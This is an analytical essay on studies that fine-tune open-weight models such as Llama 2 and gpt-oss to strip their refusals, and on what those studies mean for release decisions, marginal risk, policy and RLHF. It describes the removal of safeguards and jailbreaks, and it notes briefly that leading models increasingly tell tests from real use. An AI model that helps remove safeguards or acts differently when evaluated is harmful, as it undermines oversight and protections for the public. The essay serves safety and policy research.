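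The researchers compared their altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions that depend on practical experience | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
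| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose mistakes in protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

The Gryphon test shows why testing only the released model can mislead. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

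SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data. The two models did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that a partial reduction is not enough, though the comparison did not test the more thorough filtering that *Deep Ignorance* proposed.

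The hacking results were weaker. Training improved the model's score on professional-level challenges slightly, by an amount that could have been chance, and o3 remained ahead on all of these tests. The researchers estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They also tried five simulated networks, where an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and no model succeeded on any of them without hints.

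Removing refusals could not help with these tests because the original gpt-oss had never refused them. Most of the failures came from general faults, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and extra training in hacking did little to correct these. Stronger models have since overcome many such faults. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Repeating the 2025 test before publishing the weights of a model with those skills would probably produce a very different result.

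### How the results fed into the release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study's tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, so it considered the release unlikely to advance what open-weight models could do. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

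The comparison probably makes gpt-oss look too dangerous relative to other open-weight models, because the researchers did not fine-tune the others. An attacker could improve those models too, which would narrow or reverse any lead gpt-oss had. But the study may understate the danger in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, the tools they gave the model were simple, and most of their tests used harmless tasks as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

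They also warn against relying too much on comparisons. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, models can become dangerous without any single company taking a large step. So they want developers to consider a model's absolute risk too.

### What outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kang had co-written the 2023 paper by Zhan and colleagues on removing GPT-4's safety training. The reviewers saw a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from an altered o4-mini, and met the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

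Some of the changes were substantial. METR (2025) reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. On METR's advice, OpenAI also added the training on faulty protocols and reported results for a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed but no extra biology training. Those results help readers see how much of the altered model's score comes from willingness to answer and how much from ability.

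METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. During the approval process, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study because OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

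METR's main criticism is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for what counts as High. The company said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not tell METR what they were. This matters because the finding that gpt-oss was below High rests partly on a comparison with o3, which was a close case. o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check the thresholds it used.

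Anyone can download gpt-oss and repeat the kind of experiment that outsiders ran in 2023. But few have OpenAI's training methods or a million dollars for computing, and OpenAI did not release the altered model. To judge how dangerous the model could become in expert hands, the public depends largely on OpenAI's account and on reviewers who saw what OpenAI chose to show them.

### A second developer

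Wallace and colleagues wrote that they had little earlier work on open-weight releases to learn from, and that they hoped other developers would find their method useful. A year later, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described a similar test. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, so the idea may have reached the company through former OpenAI staff as much as through published papers.

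Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities before it released the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. One of the four was FAR.AI, where most of the Pelrine et al. team worked when the team fine-tuned GPT-4 in 2023. Thinking Machines also considered whether the models' ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

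Thinking Machines treated its next model more cautiously. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company launched the model on 5 November 2026 through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, and kept the weights private until outside testers had finished. Customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker during the testing. The company could still withdraw the model in that period, but it planned to publish the weights the following week, which left little time to respond if the testers found something serious.

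Thinking Machines also offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for outside safety projects on open-weight models, including work on making models safer to release (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants bring new users to the company's product, but they give independent researchers far more computing power than the October 2023 teams reported paying for.

The practices of two companies don't establish what the whole industry does. Meta, Google, Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek may also test their models by fine-tuning them for harm before publishing the weights, but only their own reports could establish this. The gpt-oss study doesn't provide that evidence, because OpenAI tested the three Chinese models without altering their weights.

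### Did the October papers cause the change?

The dates allow for some influence, but they also show that part of the practice is older than the papers.

| Date | What the developer did | Connection with outside work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI announced that it would screen customers' training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Came before the October papers |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI began to filter some harmful requests from training data | Followed Zhan and colleagues' report to the company |
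| March 2024 | OpenAI called for fine-tuning tests of the most expensive open-weight models | Came later and named none of the 2023 papers |
| 2024 | Google and Meta reported how often their released models refused | Came later, with no visible effect |
| August 2025 | OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss | Cited Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper |
| July 2026 | Thinking Machines reported a worst-case study of Inkling | Used FAR.AI as an outside tester |

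Only the second row shows a developer changing something soon after outsiders told it about a problem, and even then OpenAI may already have been planning the filter.

Wallace and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues twice, once to say that attackers may fine-tune open-weight models and once as evidence that such training can remove safeguards. They do not cite the October 2023 papers by Qi and colleagues, Gade and colleagues or Lermen and colleagues, but they do cite a later paper by some of Qi's team on the durability of safeguards, and Henderson and colleagues' work on self-destructing models. The researchers knew the papers they cited, but OpenAI might have run the test even without that work.

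In the model card, OpenAI presents the test as an application of its own "longstanding views" and quotes its March 2024 comment. That comment came five months after the October papers, and Qi and colleagues had sent OpenAI their results before publishing, so outside work could have shaped OpenAI's position. But OpenAI also said it was already modifying models in its risk assessments, which suggests that it had internal reasons for the policy too.

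The gap of almost two years between the October papers and the gpt-oss study is weak evidence that the papers didn't influence developers, because OpenAI released no open-weight language model in that period. The 2024 reports by Google and Meta are stronger evidence. If the October papers had quickly changed how developers assess open-weight models, the change should have appeared in those reports first.

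Some of the influence probably came through individual researchers. Kang, who had helped remove GPT-4's safety training, later reviewed OpenAI's method. Eric Wallace, the first author of the gpt-oss study, had co-written a 2024 paper on malicious fine-tuning with several academics. By 2025, outside research was hard to separate from OpenAI's own.

### The case that the laboratories were ahead

A sceptic could argue that developers learned very little from the October papers, because outsiders were only the first to publish what the laboratories already expected. OpenAI had anticipated harmful training data in August 2023, and by 2025 it was routinely making versions of its models that did not refuse, including one of ChatGPT Agent.

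The sceptic could add that the laboratories' tests are much more thorough. Outside researchers mostly counted refusals, whereas OpenAI measured dangerous capabilities directly, compared the results with those of experts and other models, and trained its model with methods that few outsiders could match. OpenAI's 2025 study is more useful than anything from October 2023 for judging whether an open-weight model is safe to release.

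This is mostly right about depth. It is less convincing about who was ahead, because OpenAI published its tests in 2025 and no comparable study from before the October papers is public. The 2025 results also suggest that the cheaper experiments had some value. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered model's improvement in biology to the loss of its refusals and the use of a web browser, and the outsiders had already shown that almost anyone could remove a model's refusals.

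## How much does the finding matter?

Some readers of the October 2023 results accepted that fine-tuning removes refusals but doubted that this made anyone less safe. Meta had already published models that were never trained to refuse, and a model that stops refusing can perhaps only repeat what a search engine would find. Others thought the finding was important and objected to its publication.

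### The base model was already public

Someone who wanted help with fraud could fine-tune Llama 2's base model to follow instructions, as Hartford did, without having to remove any safety training.

In online comments about *unRLHF*, Gade agreed that this was unsurprising. But he said models made from a base model were "arguably not as helpful/nice to talk to" as his team's model, which they had made from the chat version. He based this on a handful of conversations, and said the team planned to collect people's ratings.

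The ratings in *BadLlama* mostly supported him. His team's model scored modestly higher than Hartford's, but the two models were also trained on different data. A cleaner test would fine-tune Llama 2's base and chat versions on the same harmful examples and compare their answers.

A plausible reason for the difference is that Meta used human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat to be helpful as well as safe, and harmful fine-tuning leaves most of the helpfulness in place. Someone who starts from the chat model gets the benefit of that training for free.

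The objection is therefore largely right about Llama 2. People who wanted a model without refusals could already make one, and the October method gave them a somewhat better one. The objection doesn't apply to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, because OpenAI had not published the weights of their base versions.

Meta could also reply that it never designed its safety training to survive retraining. On this view, the training gives ordinary users a model that behaves well as released, and anyone with the skill to alter the model is free to do so. Gade pointed out that Meta held back a version with 34 billion weights because it did not meet the company's safety standards. But that decision is equally consistent with Meta's reply, since a company worried about deliberate alteration would be unlikely to have published the base models.

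Meta did not design the safety training to withstand fine-tuning, so faulting the training for that failure is unfair. But critics can fairly object when a company cites the training as a reason to think open release is responsible, as Zuckerberg did in his remarks to the Senate forum. Anyone who defends the release by noting that the base model is also public concedes that the chat model's refusals did not protect against determined misuse.

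### Marginal risk

To decide whether a release makes people less safe, one has to compare it with what would happen otherwise. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk. It is the additional risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with release}}-R_{\text{without release}}$$

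A refusal rate doesn't measure how much a model adds to the risk of harm. A model could answer every harmful request without adding to that risk if its answers were useless or already easy to find.

The paper's 25 authors included a researcher at Meta and Henderson, who had helped measure the effect of fine-tuning. They set out six steps for assessing a given kind of misuse and worked through two examples.

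| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can take the images down |
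| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Documented harm, from models fine-tuned to depict particular people |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Stopping the models is infeasible, though acting against specialised versions and the images is possible |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will continue to be misused |

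Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. The second case concerns image generators fine-tuned to reproduce a person's likeness, so it is not an example of the October finding, but it shows that the freedom to retrain a model has led to real harm.

They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

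### Answers that are already on the internet

One commenter on the Palisade researchers' post *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* argued that current models could at most provide information that was already on the internet, and that recipes for drugs or explosives were easier to find with a search. Zuckerberg had said much the same to the senators.

Evidence at the time suggested that language models added little to the risk from weapons. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report by the NTIA, concluded that no current model, open or closed, helped people more than the internet did with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that reached a similar result for biological attacks. Lermen and colleagues themselves acknowledged "considerable uncertainty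 about the scope of risks from current models".

The comparison with a search engine works less well for misuse that depends more on labour than on information. Gade thought the most likely uses of an altered model were phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and large-scale propaganda. A search engine can find an example of a phishing email, but it can't write a thousand of them, each for a different victim. Even so, the marginal risk could be small, because email filters can catch many such messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

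Another commenter on the Palisade post suggested comparing an altered model with an ordinary closed chatbot. People can often get malicious code from a chatbot by inventing an innocent reason for needing it, so fine-tuning might save them only a little time. The post's author replied that this would be hard for requests such as a threat of a mass shooting, and that future chatbots might detect the pretence. Lermen and colleagues' own tests support part of this reply. The original Llama models still refused many requests after a simple jailbreak, while the fine-tuned models hardly ever refused. A provider can also improve a closed model's defences after people find a weakness, which it cannot do for copies of a model on other people's computers.

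### How the argument changes as models improve

Removing refusals gives a user access to whatever the model can do, so the finding matters more as models become more capable. In 2023, models had little dangerous ability to expose. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) gave two reasons to expect this to continue. In cybersecurity, models were poor at inventing attacks unlike those in their training data. In biology, an attacker needs specialised materials, which are costly and monitored by the authorities.

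The first reason no longer holds, judging by Anthropic's report on the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found. The second has held up better, since a model that no longer refuses requests still cannot provide a laboratory. But it is less reassuring if models can help people with practical laboratory skills, and OpenAI was testing for those skills by 2025.

How much the finding matters also depends on how soon open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 that put the delay at 6 to 12 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, put it at about four months. These figures describe general ability, and the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

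When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, the provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A few months later, the same ability may be available in an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove. The shorter this delay, the more reason for concern, because defenders have less time to prepare, for example by using the closed model to find and repair flaws in their software. But a short delay also weakens the case for restricting any one company, since a developer that withholds its weights may only postpone the ability's spread until a competitor publishes a similar model.

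Comparing each new model with existing ones has a further weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose each release raises the total risk by 3% over what it was before, which looks negligible every time. After 20 releases the risk is

$$R_{20}=R_0\times 1.03^{20}\approx 1.81\,R_0$$

so it has risen by 81%, although no single developer did much to increase it. The report's remedy is to set a limit on tolerable risk before comparing models. It adds that better defences can keep the marginal risk low even as models improve.

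Risk can also increase after a model's release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards. Further fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards. The framework therefore recommends agreeing in advance which changes would prompt a new evaluation. The results of that evaluation could inform defenders and later releases, but the developer could not withdraw an open-weight model.

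### Publishing a problem without a fix

The sharpest criticism of the Palisade researchers came from other people working on AI safety. One commenter said they had found the same effect but kept quiet because they had no solution, and thought it inappropriate to publicise a danger without offering one. Another commenter's team planned to take similar results to politicians privately.

The argument for keeping the finding secret is strongest for open-weight models. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can wait for the developer to fix it before they publish. Meta could not fix copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, so publication might give attackers an idea without protecting anyone from it.

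In reply, the post's author reported asking a good number of people whether publication would add to the danger, and believed it was necessary to show that "current safety training is not LoRA-proof". Gade at first wanted to reveal only that safety training could be removed. He added the cost because it strengthened the argument while revealing little about the method.

Secrecy would probably not have lasted. Three commenters reported having seen the effect in their own work, one of them while fine-tuning GPT-3.5. Their accounts are unverified, but several groups published the same result within weeks of each other, so the discovery did not depend on any one group. An attacker who thought of fine-tuning a model would have learned on the first attempt that it worked. Regulators and businesses were unlikely to run the experiment, so they had more to gain than attackers from the published refusal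 rates and costs.

Nobody has measured how much misuse the papers encouraged, and doing so would be hard. Some of the benefits are visible. OpenAI added a filter after Zhan and colleagues contacted it, and other researchers began to test defences. On balance, the case for publishing the effect and what it costs to produce is good. The case for publishing training data or altered models is much weaker, because they would save an attacker work and add little to the argument.

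Researchers had few rules to follow. In a Stanford HAI brief, Henderson, Qi and their colleagues say they found that some people who had broken models' safeguards published detailed instructions for cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites. The brief recommends that governments issue guidelines for releasing such material and create "safe harbors" to protect researchers from unnecessary liability when they test models responsibly.

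### What governments made of it

US President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, treated safeguards as removable. It covered "dual-use foundation models", large general models that pose serious risks to security or public health. The definition included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards. The order dates from the same month as the papers, so there is little reason to think they inspired the wording.

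The order also called for the NTIA report, which appeared in July 2024 after the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA wrote that "adversarial actors can remove safeguards from open models via fine-tuning" and then distribute the modified models freely, which limits the value of the safeguards. It recognised that people could fine-tune closed models too, but noted that a provider can check the data and mix in safety examples, and that these measures do not reliably work once the weights are public. NTIA thus drew a sharper distinction between open and closed models than the Stanford HAI brief had.

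NTIA nevertheless recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence, track how far open models trailed closed ones, and be ready to act.

NTIA admitted that, under this approach, evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. The report also covered only models with at least 10 billion weights, which excluded the 7-billion-weight models in the October experiments. NTIA warned that smaller models might come to match the abilities of larger ones.

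In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts had drafted. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the code's examples of safety measures for developers to consider include fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests and widening access in stages, starting with registered users who reach the model through the company's servers.

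The October results mean that refusal training does little to stop deliberate misuse once the weights are public, because users can reverse it. Staged access remains useful until the developer publishes the weights, because the developer can watch how people use the model and stop the release if it finds a serious problem.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, advises on how to judge a release, describing a broad consensus that governments and companies should assess openness by its marginal risk. It describes technical ways of reducing the risks of open-weight release as "still emerging" and often reducing the benefits of openness. By 2025, official documents assumed that refusals would not protect an open-weight model, but they did not recommend a general ban on publishing weights.

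### The best case on each side

Supporters of open weights can accept all the findings in the October papers, because they argue that the ability to change a model is valuable for the same reason it is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let many people decide what a model should do, while closed models leave that decision to a few companies. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone else. A researcher simulating how people behave online may need a model that can write toxic text, which most closed models would refuse to do.

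Open weights also let outsiders check companies' claims. Three of the four October papers tested only models with public weights, and the fourth used one for half of its work. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, outsiders would have learned much less about how fragile its safety training was. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on a downloaded model, but not on a closed one that the company has retired.

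The opponents' best argument is that developers can't take back a model's weights once they release them, and they don't fully know what the model can do. A developer that underestimates a closed model can still restrict access to it. The Palisade researchers also argue that work on making AI safe loses much of its value if anyone can take a powerful model and leave out the safety measures. They acknowledge that open weights help some safety research, but expect the harm from future releases to outweigh this benefit.

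The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous the next models will be, whether attackers or defenders will gain more from them, and whether someone else would publish a similar model anyway. The October experiments do not resolve these disagreements, but they do rule out the argument that a model is safe to publish because it refuses harmful requests. A developer has to show instead that the model would be acceptable without its refusals, or that the benefits justify the risk. Kapoor and colleagues' framework is not enough to make that judgement, since they say it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

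### What the finding shows about RLHF

Safety-trained models could already write harmful answers before fine-tuning removed their safeguards. The Stanford HAI brief's statement that fine-tuning "reveals undesirable underlying behaviors" is accurate in that sense. But it comes close to saying that RLHF only hid the models' bad values and never gave them good ones, and it goes too far if it means that the altered model is the real one.

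Later training can change almost any behaviour that earlier training produced, so changing a behaviour doesn't show that the model never properly learned it. In the toy example used earlier, safety training left the model with a 1.8% chance of complying, and five compliant examples raised this to about 55%. If a model instead started with a 98.2% chance of complying, five example refusals would lower it to about 45% by the same arithmetic. Willingness to do harm is exactly as fragile as refusal in this example, so we can't tell from fragility which of the two is the model's true character.

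Real models may be less symmetrical, as Ji and colleagues suggest in their theory of elasticity. Researchers would have to compare refusal with other habits that models learn late to find out whether it is unusually fragile. They could test how many examples it takes to make a chat model ignore ordinary instructions or always answer rudely. If ten examples were enough for those too, the October result would be about fine-tuning in general rather than safety.

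The experiments also cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta had used two other techniques alongside it to make Llama 2-Chat safe, and harmful fine-tuning overcame all three together. Some of what the models learned from RLHF probably survived, since they were still good at following instructions after being altered, and Gade preferred his altered model to one made from a base model. The effects of RLHF apparently lasted wherever the harmful examples did not contradict them.

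Harmless fine-tuning and jailbreaks are better evidence than harmful fine-tuning that safety training is shallow. Harmful fine-tuning is meant to change how a model responds to harmful requests, so its success is unsurprising. Training on recipes or arithmetic is not meant to do this, and a thoroughly learned disposition ought to survive it. In 2023 such training often weakened refusals, although some newer models have held up better. Jailbreaks change only the prompt, so they show that some ways of asking get past the original model's refusals.

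The original Llama 2-Chat refused most of the harmful requests in the October tests. Its weights are easy to change, but that doesn't affect how the unaltered model responds, and it doesn't show that the model would suddenly turn harmful in ordinary use. To find out whether it would, researchers have to study the unaltered model in many situations. This is becoming harder because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

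The experiments are even less informative about models more capable than the people who rate them. RLHF depends on people recognising which of two answers is better. Raters can easily tell that a model should not write a scam email, and the October tests consisted mostly of requests like that. If a model produces a proof or a large program that raters cannot check, they may prefer an answer that looks right to one that is right, and the reward model will learn their mistake. Making refusals impossible to remove would not fix this, because it could happen even in a model that nobody has tampered with and that refuses every request on a list of harmful ones.
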